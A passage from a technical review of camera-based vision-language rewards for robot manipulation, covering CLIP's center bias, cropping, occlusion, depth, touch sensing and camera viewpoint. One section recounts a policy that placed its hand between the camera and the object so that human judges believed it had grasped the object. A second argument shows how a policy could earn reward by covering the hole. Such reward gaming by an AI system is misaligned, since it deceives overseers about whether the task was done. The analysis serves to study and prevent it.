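Chew and colleagues conclude that the concept vanishes from the embedding. This goes further than their evidence, because a word can have some weight without being in the top eight. SpLiCE also describes the image using only text embeddings, so it would miss information in the vector that no caption captures, though an image-text reward would miss it too.

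They then looked at attention in the encoder's last layer. The class token attended mainly to the table in the middle, while some patch tokens attended to a bottle and a socket away from the center. They infer that the encoder has information about these objects but loses it when the class token combines the patches into one vector.

Attention maps alone can't establish that. The table is large as well as central, so the same map would appear if the class token favored large objects. The last layer shows only the final exchange of information between tokens, and the class token may have received information about the bottle in an earlier layer. Attention weights also don't show what the attended tokens contain.

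Two studies of left and right provide better evidence that pooling loses spatial information, but they don't show that it loses the object itself. In *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, Li, Koh and Du (2024) attached a language model to a frozen CLIP encoder and tested it on What'sUp. With the patch tokens as input, the system told left from right 84.5% of the time on the photographs with furniture. A second version, trained with only the class token, scored 44.2%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Both versions used the same encoder, so the patch tokens contained usable information about left and right that the language model couldn't get from the class token.

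This leaves open whether the information was missing from the class token or just hard to extract. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (Mostajabdaveh and Zhou, 2026) found cases of both in a study of ten encoders. On What'sUp photographs, linear probes recovered left and right from the pooled embedding with 65% to 94% accuracy, while similarity to captions distinguished them no better than chance. On synthetic images of two objects on a plain background, the pooled embedding showed whether the objects were side by side or one above the other. But for nine of the ten encoders, it did not show which object was on which side, though the patch tokens did.

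Some of those ten encoders have no class token and pool the patches by averaging or with a separate attention step. Chew and colleagues examined attention only in models with a class token and leave the cause in other designs to future work. SigLIP has no class token but still has a gap of 27.5 points on What'sUp, so the bias doesn't require a class token, and the attention maps can't explain it in every model.

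CLIP also computes the image embedding without access to the goal text, so the text cannot direct the class token's attention to a peg. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models that take an instruction along with the image. These models picked points near the center when told to view the image freely, but not when told to search for an object. The points were the models' answers, not attention weights, so the comparison with CLIP is loose.

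### Drawn boxes and redistributed attention

Chew and colleagues tested two remedies, neither of which requires retraining. The simpler one is to draw on the image. Shtedritski, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2023) showed in *What does CLIP know about a red circle?* that a red circle makes CLIP's embedding reflect what is inside the circle. When matching the names of a bird's body parts to locations in a photograph, CLIP got 58.2% right with circles and 25.5% with crops around each location. They attribute the circle's effect to marked-up pictures on the internet, which are rare. Only larger models responded reliably. A circle also made CLIP more likely to label a person as a criminal or a missing person, probably because news outlets mark people this way. According to *FALIP* (2024), a circle mostly changes attention in the last four layers.

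Chew and colleagues used an object detector, Grounding DINO, to find the objects and drew red boxes around them. Their other remedy, attention redistribution, changes the last layer directly. Let aⱼ be the class token's attention to token j, where token 0 is the class token itself and tokens 1 to N are the patches. These weights add up to 1. The method sets the class token's attention to itself to zero and rescales the rest:

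$$a'_0 = 0, \qquad a'_j = \frac{a_j}{1 - a_0} \;\; \text{for every patch } j$$

The table shows how each remedy changed accuracy on What'sUp, in percentage points.

| Model | Boxes, center | Boxes, off-center | Redistribution, center | Redistribution, off-center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/32 | −8.7 | −10.1 | +13.3 | +17.3 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | −6.6 | 0.0 | +0.1 | +0.6 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | −6.7 | +12.8 | +2.9 | +14.7 |
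| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | −6.6 | +10.5 | +1.9 | +2.9 |
| EVA02 ViT-L/14, 336-pixel input | +1.9 | +40.0 | not tested | not tested |

Across all 17 models, boxes raised off-center accuracy by 7.7 points on average but lowered center accuracy by about 7. On GRID, boxes lowered average off-center accuracy for four models from 22.1% to 19.8% and widened the gap from 3.5 to 4.8 points. In a robot reward, the detector would also have to find the peg in every frame, and a box that appears or disappears between frames would change the score even if nothing moved.

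Redistribution is safer, since it never lowered accuracy on What'sUp, but it does little about center bias because it multiplies every patch's weight by the same factor. If the table got ten times as much attention as the bottle before, it still does afterward. For OpenAI's ViT-B/32, accuracy rose for both central and off-center objects, so the gap between them only shrank from 31 to 27 points. On GRID, where position is the only difference, the average gap went from 3.45 to 3.43 points.

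The higher accuracy suggests that the last layer's patch tokens contain information that the class token was underusing, but it doesn't show that central patches get too much weight. Showing that would require shifting weight from the central patches to the outer ones and checking whether the gap closes.

Chew and colleagues suggest that stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images) might prevent the bias during pretraining, but a result from Fatima and colleagues is discouraging. With 56-pixel objects on unrelated backgrounds, a ResNet-50 trained with more augmentation did better than the standard version when the object was in the center (13.2% against 8.7%) but worse when it was in the corner (4.5% against 7.0%).

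### What the default crop removes

The default crop to the central square can cut out an object near the edge before the image reaches the encoder. In the peg example, it removes 25% of the 640-by-480 frame, or about 11 cm of the table on each side at the peg's distance. A 1280-by-720 frame, the usual widescreen format, loses about 44%.

The loss of objects through cropping is unrelated to center bias, and no change to the model's attention can repair it. Chew and colleagues ruled it out in their own tests. The GRID images were already square, and they checked that the objects in every What'sUp photograph were still visible after the crop. An engineer who feeds camera frames to CLIP has to make the same check, because cropping is a common default. Keras' *CLIPImageConverter*, for example, crops unless the user changes the settings.

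Padding keeps the whole frame. OpenCLIP has an option to scale the longer side to 224 pixels and fill the rest of the square with gray. This shrinks the peg to about 5 pixels, as squashing the frame does. Objects in a widescreen frame shrink more, to 56% of the width they would have with the crop.

### Testing center bias on robot frames

All these experiments used photographs or synthetic images, and none computed a reward for a robot. They measured whether a model recognizes an object, but a peg reward has to distinguish an inserted peg from a near miss at nearly the same place in the frame. When the block is near the edge, center bias could shrink the difference between the two scores, or it could lower both equally, which would do less harm.

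If CLIP responds more strongly to a peg in the middle of the image, the reward may rise as the arm carries the peg toward the middle, even when the hole is near the edge.

A test could start with wide, high-resolution frames of inserted pegs and near misses. The experimenter would crop square windows of equal size from each frame, with the block in the middle of some windows and near the edge of others. Unlike moving the block across the table, cropping keeps the peg's size and the viewing angle fixed. For each block position, the experimenter would measure the difference in average reward between inserted pegs and near misses, and compare it with the spread of rewards within each group. The test needs many scenes because each window shows a different part of the background.

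Aiming the camera at the block should help if the difference is clear when the block is in the middle of the image and shrinks as the block moves toward the edge. If the difference is smaller than the spread even with the block in the middle, center bias is not the main problem.

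## What the camera cannot show: occlusion, depth and contact

Pooling or center bias can weaken the peg's contribution to the embedding, but the peg is still in the image, so a crop or a better encoder may recover it. A better encoder doesn't help when the image lacks the information, as when the gripper covers the hole or the peg is a centimeter too close to the camera.

### Same image, same reward

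A camera turns the state s of the scene into an image I(s). A reward that depends on this image alone has the form R(s) = F(I(s)), where F covers everything after the camera, including preprocessing, the encoder and the comparison with the goal text. Now take a success s₊ and a failure s₋ that happen to produce the same image. F receives the same input both times, so it returns the same number:

$$I(s_+) = I(s_-) \quad \Longrightarrow \quad R(s_+) = R(s_-)$$

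The argument holds for any F, including CLIP's pooled embedding, the patch tokens, an encoder fine-tuned on robot images, and a person who scores the picture by eye.

Real frames are never identical down to the last pixel, because of sensor noise and small changes in lighting. The argument therefore needs a statistical version. Let p₊ and p₋ be the distributions of images from successes and failures. If successes and failures are equally common, no classifier that sees only the image can have an error rate below

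$$\text{error}_{\min} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(1 - \mathrm{TV}(p_+, p_-)\big)$$

where TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 when the two distributions coincide and 1 when they don't overlap. Suppose the gripper covers the hole in 20% of successes and 20% of failures, and the covered images look alike in both groups. TV is then at most 0.8, and even a perfect encoder gets at least 10% of the states wrong.

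Training can turn this modest error rate into a total failure. Suppose the reward is a calibrated estimate of the probability of success, and half the training scenes with a covered hole were successes. The reward for a covered hole is then 0.5, so a policy can receive 0.5 in every frame by covering the hole without ever inserting the peg.

If a linear classifier can't separate inserted pegs from near misses, the problem may be the camera and not the encoder. An engineer can often tell which by asking a person to sort the full-resolution frames. If the person can't do it either, a new encoder is unlikely to help.

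An extra input helps if it differs between success and failure. An earlier frame may show the peg entering the hole before the gripper covers it. A later frame also works if the robot lets go and backs away before the software computes the reward. A second camera may have a clear view. The robot's joint readings give the position of the gripper, and the gap between its fingers shows whether they closed on something 2 cm wide or on nothing. Joint readings don't locate an object that the robot isn't holding, though. *VTAM* (2026) gives the example of a gripper that follows its intended path exactly but closes above a fragile chip. Touch sensors measure contact directly.

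### Why the gripper covers the object at the decisive moment

To hold an object, a gripper has to put a finger on each side of it, with the rest of the hand close behind. The hand therefore blocks more lines of sight as the robot gets closer to success. In the peg example, a hand 8 cm wide would be about 28 pixels across in CLIP's input, four times the width of the peg.

Mounting the camera on the wrist only partly solves this. The camera looks past the fingers, but once the gripper holds the peg, the peg is between the camera and the hole. *FELT* (2026) describes a peg-insertion task in which the peg and gripper partly hide the scene while the peg touches the edges of the hole.

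When the hand covers the peg, the hand's visible position is still indirect evidence of whether the peg is inserted. If the hole is 3 cm deep, the hand ends up 3 cm lower with the peg inserted than with the peg resting on the block, a difference of about 10 pixels in a side view. But the goal text, "a peg inserted in a hole", doesn't mention the hand's height, so there is little reason to expect the similarity to be higher when the hand is lower. An empty hand at the same height would produce much the same image if the peg had fallen behind the block.

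After inserting a peg, a robot can let go and back away, but when the goal is to hold an object, the hand has to stay where it is. In *TACTIC* (2026), a study of touch sensing, the robot returns to its starting pose after plugging in a USB-C connector, so a camera could check the result with no hand in the way.

### Policies with a blocked view

The best recent measurements of occlusion are of its effect on policies. They show how much performance a robot loses when it can't see an object and how much another view restores, but they don't show how a reward scores a state the camera can't see.

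In *LIBERO-Occ*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. They took scenes from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks, and added an object to each one directly between the main camera and something the task requires. They discarded scenes in which the new object hid too little, hid the target almost completely, or collided with something. They also replayed the original demonstration in each scene and kept only the scenes where it still succeeded, which left 2,000 tasks. The robot had only the main camera.

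| Policy | Original tasks | All occluded tasks | Object to move hidden | Destination hidden | Both hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniVLA | 88.3% | 57.1% | 47.8% | 81.9% | 28.0% |
| π0 | 89.3% | 49.3% | 40.8% | 70.8% | 25.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.8% | 48.0% | 35.2% | 77.9% | 16.6% |
| OpenVLA | 92.7% | 40.7% | 28.9% | 67.5% | 13.4% |
| π0.5 | 90.0% | 40.6% | 29.8% | 67.9% | 9.7% |

Success fell by 31 to 52 points. A hidden destination did much less harm than a hidden object, and Li and colleagues suggest this is because placing an object tolerates more error than grasping one. A peg hole tolerates very little error, so this result may not carry over to insertion.

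They define severity as the share of the target's visible area that the added object hides. The labels are relative to each group of tasks, with the least hidden quarter counted as "light". A light occlusion could therefore hide almost 60% of the target in one of the four groups, but at most 37% in another. Success generally fell as severity rose.

Some of the loss may occur because an unfamiliar object in the scene can confuse a policy even if it hides nothing. But missing information seems to matter a great deal, since adding the real image from a wrist camera raised success by 2.2 to 8.3 points on the original tasks and by 22.1 to 45.5 points on the occluded ones.

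Li and colleagues also trained a model to generate the wrist camera's image from the main camera's image and the instruction, then to choose actions using both images. It succeeded on 65.1% of the occluded tasks, against 57.1% for the best existing policy. It reached 74.0% when given the real wrist image instead. A generated view can help a policy make better use of a partly visible object and of what it learned about typical scenes. But the generated view is computed from the main camera's image, so it falls under F in the argument above. If success and failure look the same in the main camera's image, a reward that uses the generated view also scores them the same.

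The occluders in LIBERO-Occ were objects standing in the scene, whereas a gripper moves and covers the target only near the end. A policy can also succeed without seeing its target if it guesses the position correctly, but a reward has to determine whether the guess was right.

### Moving the camera to see again

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering the View*, studied robots that can look around an obstacle. Their benchmark, BAVO-Bench, has five simulated tasks for two arms, such as stacking blocks and handing over a cube. A third arm carries the only camera. One condition has no obstacles. In another, an obstacle blocks the camera's view of the target at the start and again at two fixed stages. In a third, obstacles appear at the start and up to six more times at unpredictable moments. All the policies learned from 100 demonstrations per task, with obstacles at the fixed stages.

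To measure whether moving the camera helped, they compared the actual view with the view from a camera frozen in place. Let V(C, x) be the share of the target that is visible from camera position C when the scene is in state x, relative to what the same camera would see without the obstacle. Over the H steps after an obstacle appears, the gain from camera motion is

$$\mathrm{CVG} = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \big[ V(C_h, x_h) - V(C_0, x_h) \big]$$

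Both terms use the same scene state, so the measure gives no credit when the target simply moves out from behind the obstacle.

| Policy | Success, no obstacles | Success, fixed stages | Success, random times | Visibility gain, random times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-FAR (their own) | 50.0% | 69.7% | 20.3% | 34.8 points |
| ManiFlow | 45.7% | 60.7% | 15.0% | 28.6 points |
| ACT | 10.3% | 24.7% | 15.7% | 19.1 points |
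| π0.5 | 13.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% | 34.4 points |

Every policy did better with obstacles at fixed stages than with none, presumably because all the demonstrations contained such obstacles. The table therefore doesn't measure how much occlusion lowers success rates, but it does show that a policy can regain its view and still fail. π0.5 regained almost as much visibility as the best policy but succeeded in only 4% of episodes. On block stacking, no policy succeeded when obstacles appeared at random times, although A-FAR regained 33.5 points of visibility.

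These success rates may understate how well a reward would do, because a policy has to see the target and then move accurately under repeated interruption, while a reward only has to judge the image. When Luo and colleagues switched A-FAR from coordinates fixed to the robot's base to coordinates that move with the camera, the visibility gain stayed about the same (33.1 points instead of 34.6), but success with obstacles at random times fell from 23% to 11%. The extra failures therefore came from using the view badly.

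The visibility measure counts every pixel of the target equally, so a camera position that shows most of a block but not the rim of its hole would score well. A reward computed from that view could still fail to distinguish an inserted peg from one resting on the rim.

### Depth from a single camera

A camera can have a clear view of the peg and still give almost no information about its distance. In the simplest model of a camera, a point at distance Z, and at distance X to the side of the camera's axis, appears x pixels from the center of the image, where

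$$x = \frac{fX}{Z}$$

The constant f depends on the lens and the image size. For an image 224 pixels wide that covers 60 degrees, f is 112/tan 30°, or about 194 pixels. At 0.55 m from the camera, the peg is 7 pixels wide, as in the running example. Moving it 1 mm sideways at that distance shifts its image by 194/550, or about 0.35 pixels, and moving it 10 mm shifts its image by about 3.5 pixels.

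Moving the peg 10 mm toward the camera instead changes only its apparent size. Its width grows by 0.13 pixel, from 194 × 20/550 = 7.05 pixels to 194 × 20/540 = 7.19 pixels. In the image from a second camera to the side, at the same distance, the same movement would shift the peg by 3.5 pixels, 27 times as much. For small movements, this ratio is roughly the distance to the object divided by its width, so depth is hardest to judge for small objects far from the camera.

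A change of 0.13 pixel moves each edge of the peg by about 0.065 pixel, which changes the brightness of the pixels along the edge by 6% or 7% of the contrast between the peg and its background. A very sensitive measurement might detect that in a still scene, but an image-text reward has to detect it while the arm is moving and after preprocessing has blended neighboring pixels.

Cameras in robotics usually look down at an angle, which helps in some cases. If the peg stands on the block 10 mm in front of the hole, a camera looking down at 45 degrees shows it about 2.5 pixels from where it should be. At 10 degrees, the difference shrinks to 0.6 pixel. The angle doesn't help much when the gripper moves the peg along the camera's line of sight. Suppose the peg hovers directly above the hole and the camera looks down at 45 degrees. If the gripper moves the peg 7 mm up and 7 mm toward the camera,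 the peg is no longer above the hole, but it appears in the same place in the image and only about 2% larger. A reward meant to align the peg with the hole gives almost no guidance in this direction.

Shadows, overlaps between objects, and the point where an object meets the table also carry information about depth. But a simulator may not draw realistic shadows, and the gripper often covers the point of contact. A depth camera, like the one in Luo and colleagues' experiments, measures the distance at each pixel, but it can't measure what lies behind the gripper, and CLIP accepts only color images.

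Tight fits are difficult to judge from any camera angle. A peg that jams 1 mm before the bottom of the hole appears at most 0.35 pixel higher in the image than one that went all the way in.

### The hand that only appeared to grasp

The best-known example of a policy exploiting camera geometry comes from a learned reward in which the judges were people, not CLIP.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained policies without a programmed reward. A person watches two clips of the robot, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network then learns a reward r̂ that explains the choices. It models the probability that the person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 as

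$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

where o and a are the robot's observations and actions at each step of a clip. The policy trains on r̂ while the comparisons continue.

The grasping case appears only in the accompanying post, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). A simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object, which fooled the people judging the clips. The post doesn't report how often this happened.

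The judges' mistake enters the reward through this formula. If a real grasp and an apparent one look equally good, the judge marks the comparison as a tie. The model fits a tie best when each clip has a probability of one half of being preferred, which requires both clips to have the same total reward. The reward then doesn't favor the real grasp, which is presumably harder to learn than holding a hand in front of a camera.

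In the paper's robotics tasks, the reward network received the simulator's numerical observations, while the judges saw only video. If the grasping experiment used the same setup, the network may have had enough information to distinguish a real grasp from a false one, but the judges' answers did not train it to use that information.

Collecting more comparisons during training is normally a good defense against such exploitation. In the video game Pong, an agent trained only on early comparisons sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons throughout training prevented such problems. But more comparisons from the same camera wouldn't have fixed the false grasp, because the judges would have made the same mistake each time. The judges could answer "can't tell", and the software discarded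 those comparisons, but this option helps only when a judge notices that something is hidden. An image-text reward has no such option and gives a number for every frame.

OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to see. The same judges could then tell real grasps from apparent ones.

This case shows that a policy can find a misleading view during ordinary training, without anyone designing it as an attack. It isn't evidence about CLIP's errors, but CLIP seems unlikely to be harder to fool than a person, because its similarity scores distinguish left from right poorly.

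### RoboCLIP and the missed handle

In *RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the policies had trouble with contact even though the reward used a whole video. The method encodes a video of each episode with S3D, a video-and-language model, and compares the result with the embedding of a text or a demonstration video. The robot gets this similarity as a single reward at the end of the episode.

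In a simulated kitchen, the researchers trained policies on a single demonstration video for each task. When opening a sliding cabinet, the policy copied the demonstration's wide arc but missed the cabinet on its first swipe, then adjusted and reached the handle. In the demonstration for a hinged cabinet, the demonstrator had twisted the robot's wrist in a showy way. The policy copied the twist, missed the handle, and opened the door by pushing near the hinge.

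Both cabinets ended up open, so neither result is a false positive. The results suggest that the reward depended more on the style of the motion than on where the hand touched the cabinet. That is harmless if any way of opening the door will do, but it would matter for a robot that could damage the hinge.

Occlusion may not be the cause, because S3D receives only 32 of the 128 frames in an episode, and a contact that lasts fewer than four steps can fall between them. Sontakke and colleagues also found that on harder tasks, such as opening a faucet, policies sometimes approached the object but didn't complete the task. Further training on one demonstration that included the robot's actions turned these partial successes into complete ones.

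They also tried using CLIP to compare the last frame of each episode with a written goal, but this gave no useful training signal. They suggest that a still image lacks information about motion. But the comparison doesn't isolate the value of earlier frames, because the two models had different training data and CLIP received a written goal, while S3D received a demonstration.

### Touch and force

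Success and failure sometimes differ in force, which no camera measures directly. Christiano and colleagues met a small version of this problem and removed the standard penalties on large joint torques from their simulated tasks, because a person watching a video can't see torque.

Tightening a nut is a clearer example because, according to *TACTIC*, the task has no clear visual sign of completion. The robot has to feel when the nut is tight from how it slips and drags against the fingers. *Tactile-Conditioned Diffusion Policy for Force-Aware Robotic Manipulation* (2025) compared policies for tightening a screw. With vision alone, the robot never succeeded. It succeeded 10% of the time with a single force value, 40% with raw images from a touch sensor, and 100% with a map of the force across the sensor. Which touch signal a robot needs depends on the task, however. On picking grapes, vision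 alone also scored 0%, but the single force value did better than the raw touch images, 85% to 60%.

Touch also helps when an object is hard to see. In *Visible Touch* (2026), a robot had to pick up a transparent tube. Only policies with touch sensing tried again after a missed grasp, apparently because without it a miss looked too much like other states with little contact.

These studies gave touch data to the policy, whereas *TaRL* (2026) used it for the reward. The method trains a model on tactile demonstrations to estimate task progress from how the sensor's surface deforms over time. On a real robot, the learned reward raised success at picking up a cube from 37% to 97%. In simulation, it also worked better than giving the touch signal to the policy as an extra input.

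The study found that visual and tactile rewards are informative in different phases of a task, and that policies trained on both did best. This makes sense because a touch sensor gives the same reading everywhere until the hand touches something, so a reward from touch alone can't guide the hand to the object. Unlike an image-text reward, though, this approach needs new tactile demonstrations and a separate reward model for each task.

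A force reading can also be ambiguous after contact. *CoTacWAM* (2026) points out that a plug meets strong resistance both when it seats correctly and when it hits the panel around the socket. A reward based on only the latest force reading would score the two alike, just as a reward based on one image does when two states look the same. The system therefore detects failures with a small recurrent network that receives the history of forces and movements from both sides of the gripper. To train the network, people had to label contact events for each task.

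Some touch signals add no information to the video. *FELT* generates tactile images from vision, and in its peg task the generated images change as the peg meets the edges of the hole. This can make contact easier for a policy to use. But if the generator's only input is the camera's video, two episodes with the same video get the same tactile images, even though a physical sensor could give different readings for them.

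Physical sensors have practical problems too. *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026) found that on three contact-rich tasks, policies with touch and no wrist camera succeeded more often than policies with a wrist camera and no touch, although the difference was statistically significant on only two. The gains were smaller for placing objects, and the study used only one robot and one training run per setup. The sensors' baseline readings also changed when the researchers replaced the pads, so a reward with a fixed force threshold would need recalibration after every replacement.

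Large general-purpose models can use force readings without a special encoder. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, control a robot on five touch-dependent tasks with 20 trials each. Vision and touch together worked better than either alone. The model succeeded in 50% of trials when it received force readings as text, 30% when it received tactile images, and 48% when it received both. A reward model that answers questions about images could perhaps also take force readings as text, but half the trials still failed, and controlling a robot is a different task from judging the result.

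For the peg, force and joint readings together could distinguish insertion from jamming in most cases. The software would wait until the gripper meets resistance from below and then check the gripper's height. If the hole is 3 cm deep, the peg is probably inserted when the gripper stops 3 cm lower than it would with the peg resting on top of the block, and probably jammed when the gripper stops halfway. The check fails if the peg slides up through the fingers, which a touch sensor might detect as slip. It also requires someone to measure the height of the block and the depth of the hole.

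## Camera viewpoint and camera placement

An image-text reward can change when the camera moves, even if nothing on the table does. This view sensitivity differs from view informativeness, which is how well the images from a given camera position separate success from failure. A reward that gives 0.3 to every image has no view sensitivity, but it is useless because it can't distinguish an inserted peg from a near miss.

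Let I(s, c) be the image of state s from camera c. The view sensitivity of a reward R in state s is the standard deviation of R(I(s, c)) over a set of cameras. The informativeness of camera c is the total variation distance between the distribution of its images of successes and that of its images of failures. Informativeness depends only on the camera and the scene, whereas view sensitivity also depends on the encoder.

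Removing view sensitivity can even do harm. Suppose that camera a shows the hole and camera b doesn't, so a success s₊ and a near miss s₋ look the same from b and get the same reward there. If the reward is also the same from every camera, then

$$R(I(s_+, a)) = R(I(s_+, b)) = R(I(s_-, b)) = R(I(s_-, a))$$

Suppose camera A shows the difference between a success and a near miss, but the two look identical from camera B. If the encoder ignores viewpoint, each scene gets the same reward from both cameras, so success and near miss get the same reward even from camera A. If the reward may vary by up to ε between cameras, the rewards for success and near miss can differ by at most 2ε from camera A. Making an encoder ignore viewpoint is therefore safe only across cameras that all show the details that determine success.

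With a single fixed camera, view sensitivity may not matter. If the camera's position adds 0.02 to the reward for every frame, it adds the same total to every episode of the same length, so the ranking of those episodes doesn't change. View sensitivity does matter when someone bumps the camera during training or reuses a success threshold from another camera. For a wrist camera, it matters all the time, because the viewpoint changes whenever the arm moves.

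Policies can be extremely sensitive to camera viewpoint. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulation, a policy trained from one viewpoint succeeded 65.3% of the time from that viewpoint but 6.3% after the camera was rotated 15 degrees. *AnyCamVLA* (Heo, Woo and colleagues, 2026) reports that moving a wrist camera by 3 cm can halve a policy's success rate. Rewards may be less sensitive, because an inserted peg is a success from any angle, whereas these policies output movements relative to the robot's base, so rotating the camera changes which movement is correct for a given image.

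### Embeddings that group by camera

*MARVL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) plots the CLIP embeddings of images from five tasks in Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, with each task viewed from three cameras. The points grouped by camera rather than by task. An image was closer to images of other tasks from the same camera than to images of the same task from a different angle.

The plot is weak evidence about rewards. It uses t-SNE, which reduces long vectors to two dimensions and is designed to keep close neighbors together, so the distances between groups mean little. The Meta-World tasks also share a robot and a table, so the camera angle is one of the largest differences between images. A better test switched the camera at random every five steps during a successful episode. The raw CLIP reward fluctuated drastically with the switches, although the task was progressing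 normally.

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP to remove this effect, using a method they call scene-view decomposition. They took frames from random trajectories and rendered each scene from several cameras in simulation to make a training set of 500 images. Two copies of CLIP's ViT-B/32 image encoder process the images. The scene encoder E_s is meant to capture the robot and the objects, and the view encoder E_v is meant to capture the camera position.

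To force this division, the method mixes codes from different images. It takes the scene code from an image of scene i seen by camera n, and the view code from an image of another scene j seen by camera m. A decoder D has to combine them into a picture of scene i from camera m:

$$\hat{x}_{i,m} = D\big(E_s(x_{i,n}),\; E_v(x_{j,m})\big)$$

The simulator has the true image x_{i,m}, so the training loss can compare the decoder's output with it directly. The decoder can reconstruct the image correctly only if the scene code describes the objects and the view code describes the camera. Other loss terms penalize changes in the reconstruction when codes that should be equivalent are swapped, and pull together the scene codes of the same scene viewed from two cameras. A contrastive term keeps each scene code close to the text of its task.

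Training first updates only the decoder, then also updates the last four transformer blocks of the encoders, and finally increases the weight of the text term. It takes about two hours, and afterward only the scene encoder is used. In a new t-SNE plot, its embeddings grouped by task, and the reward stayed steady in the camera-switching test.

This makes the reward less sensitive to the camera, but it may not help with the peg. The text term pulls every frame toward its task's instruction, whether or not the robot has completed the task, so an inserted peg and a near miss would both move toward "insert the peg". The reconstruction term puts little weight on small objects such as the end of the peg, which covers about 0.1% of the image. The published reconstructions keep the arm's pose but lose fine detail. The term that matches scene codes across cameras also creates the problem described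 above. If the hole is hidden from one camera, the encoder can lower this term by leaving the hole out of the other camera's scene code.

The fine-tuned encoder is one part of a larger system. MARVL splits a task into stages, each with its own text and goal image, and moves to the next stage when the current image is similar enough to the goal image. Before computing the cosine similarity r̃, it reduces the parts of the embeddings that are unrelated to the change from start to goal. The visual reward is then

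$$r^{\text{visual}} = \sigma\big(\kappa(\tilde{r} - \theta)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, κ sets its steepness, and θ is a quantile of the scores from the first 10,000 steps. Scores that are common early in training, before the robot has learned anything, therefore earn little. The policy also gets a reward from the simulator when it truly succeeds, and it reads the positions of objects from the simulator, so the camera affects only the visual reward.

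In the ablation, success fell when the original CLIP replaced the fine-tuned encoder. The fine-tuned encoder also did much better on Panda-Gym, a simulator with a different robot arm. But it had also been trained on robot images and task texts, so these results don't show that ignoring the viewpoint caused the improvement. Fine-tuning CLIP on the same 500 images without swapping the codes would give a fairer comparison.

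They also trained policies with three different camera positions on two tasks, pressing a button and opening a drawer, and all of the policies reached high success rates. This is encouraging, but the simulator's success reward was the same from every camera and may account for part of the result. The test didn't include the original CLIP for comparison, and an opening drawer changes far more of the image than a peg does. All experiments were in simulation.

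### Four cameras around a humanoid

The best evidence that some viewpoints are more useful than others comes from *MVR* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of simulated humanoids. *MVR* filmed the robot from four angles, 90 degrees apart, and scored the videos with ViCLIP, a model that compares a video with a text the way CLIP compares an image with a text.

Scoring every step from four cameras would be slow, so MVR renders only one episode in nine, from one of the four angles. It uses the scores to train a small network f, which estimates how well a state fits the task from the simulator's description of that state, including joint angles. The policy gets its visual reward from f at every step without any new images.

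To train f, the method compares pairs of episodes. Let ψ(o) be the similarity between video o and the task text, and let f̄ be the average of f over the states in an episode. For two episodes, the method computes

$$P_{\text{video}} = \sigma\big(\psi(o) - \psi(o')\big), \qquad P_{\text{state}} = \sigma\big(\bar{f} - \bar{f}'\big)$$

The video scores and f each give an estimate of the probability that one episode fits the task better than the other, and training brings f's estimate close to the one from the scores. The two videos may come from different angles. If videos from a frontal camera always score higher, an episode can be rated the better fit just because that camera filmed it. But f has no access to the camera position, so it can't learn to predict this advantage. With enough comparisons at random angles, the advantages mostly cancel, and f approximates an average over the four views.

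Each added camera leaves fewer videos from any one angle, so the cancellation takes more data. MVR adds a regularizer to help with this. It represents each state by a vector g(s), averages the vectors over the episode to get ḡ, and penalizes the difference between the similarity of two videos and the similarity of the two averages:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = \big|\,\psi(o_i, o_j) - \langle \bar{g}_i, \bar{g}_j \rangle\,\big|$$

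Two videos from the same camera look more alike than two from different cameras, so this target also depends on the camera angle. The state vectors can't represent the camera, so they can at best match the typical similarity across angles.

The visual reward compares f for the current state with f for states from the ten best-scoring episodes so far. MVR multiplies this reward by a small weight and adds it to the ordinary task reward. The task reward is essential, since with the visual reward alone, returns stayed below 10 out of a possible 1,000 on all four tasks tested.

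Luo and colleagues then compared training with each fixed camera angle against training with randomly chosen angles. The table shows average returns and standard deviations. In the hardest task, Sit_Hard, the robot must sit on a chair that starts in a random place and can slide.

| Task | Task reward only | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° | Random angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 577 ± 371 | 914 ± 33 | 929 ± 11 | 912 ± 27 | 931 ± 32 | 919 ± 29 |
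| Run | 648 ± 187 | 611 ± 294 | 651 ± 165 | 875 ± 6 | 568 ± 159 | 749 ± 57 |
| Slide | 515 ± 106 | 560 ± 0 | 639 ± 131 | 647 ± 155 | 658 ± 206 | 735 ± 143 |
| Sit_Hard | 512 ± 155 | 528 ± 177 | 659 ± 164 | 452 ± 211 | 724 ± 112 | 757 ± 109 |

On Sit_Hard, the side views at 90 and 270 degrees averaged about 200 points more than the front and back views, roughly twice the standard error of that difference. This makes geometric sense, because a side view shows the gap between the robot and the chair as a distance across the image, while from the front or back the gap lies along the line of sight. The average at 180 degrees was lower than with no visual reward.

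They also report that going from one view to four raised returns by 96 to 98 points on Run, Slide and Sit_Hard. Those gains match the difference between random angles and the 90-degree camera. Compared with the best single camera for each task, random angles scored 77 points higher on Slide and 33 higher on Sit_Hard, but 126 lower on Run, where the 180-degree camera did best. One fixed camera may therefore do better if the best position is known. Otherwise, random angles are a reasonable choice.

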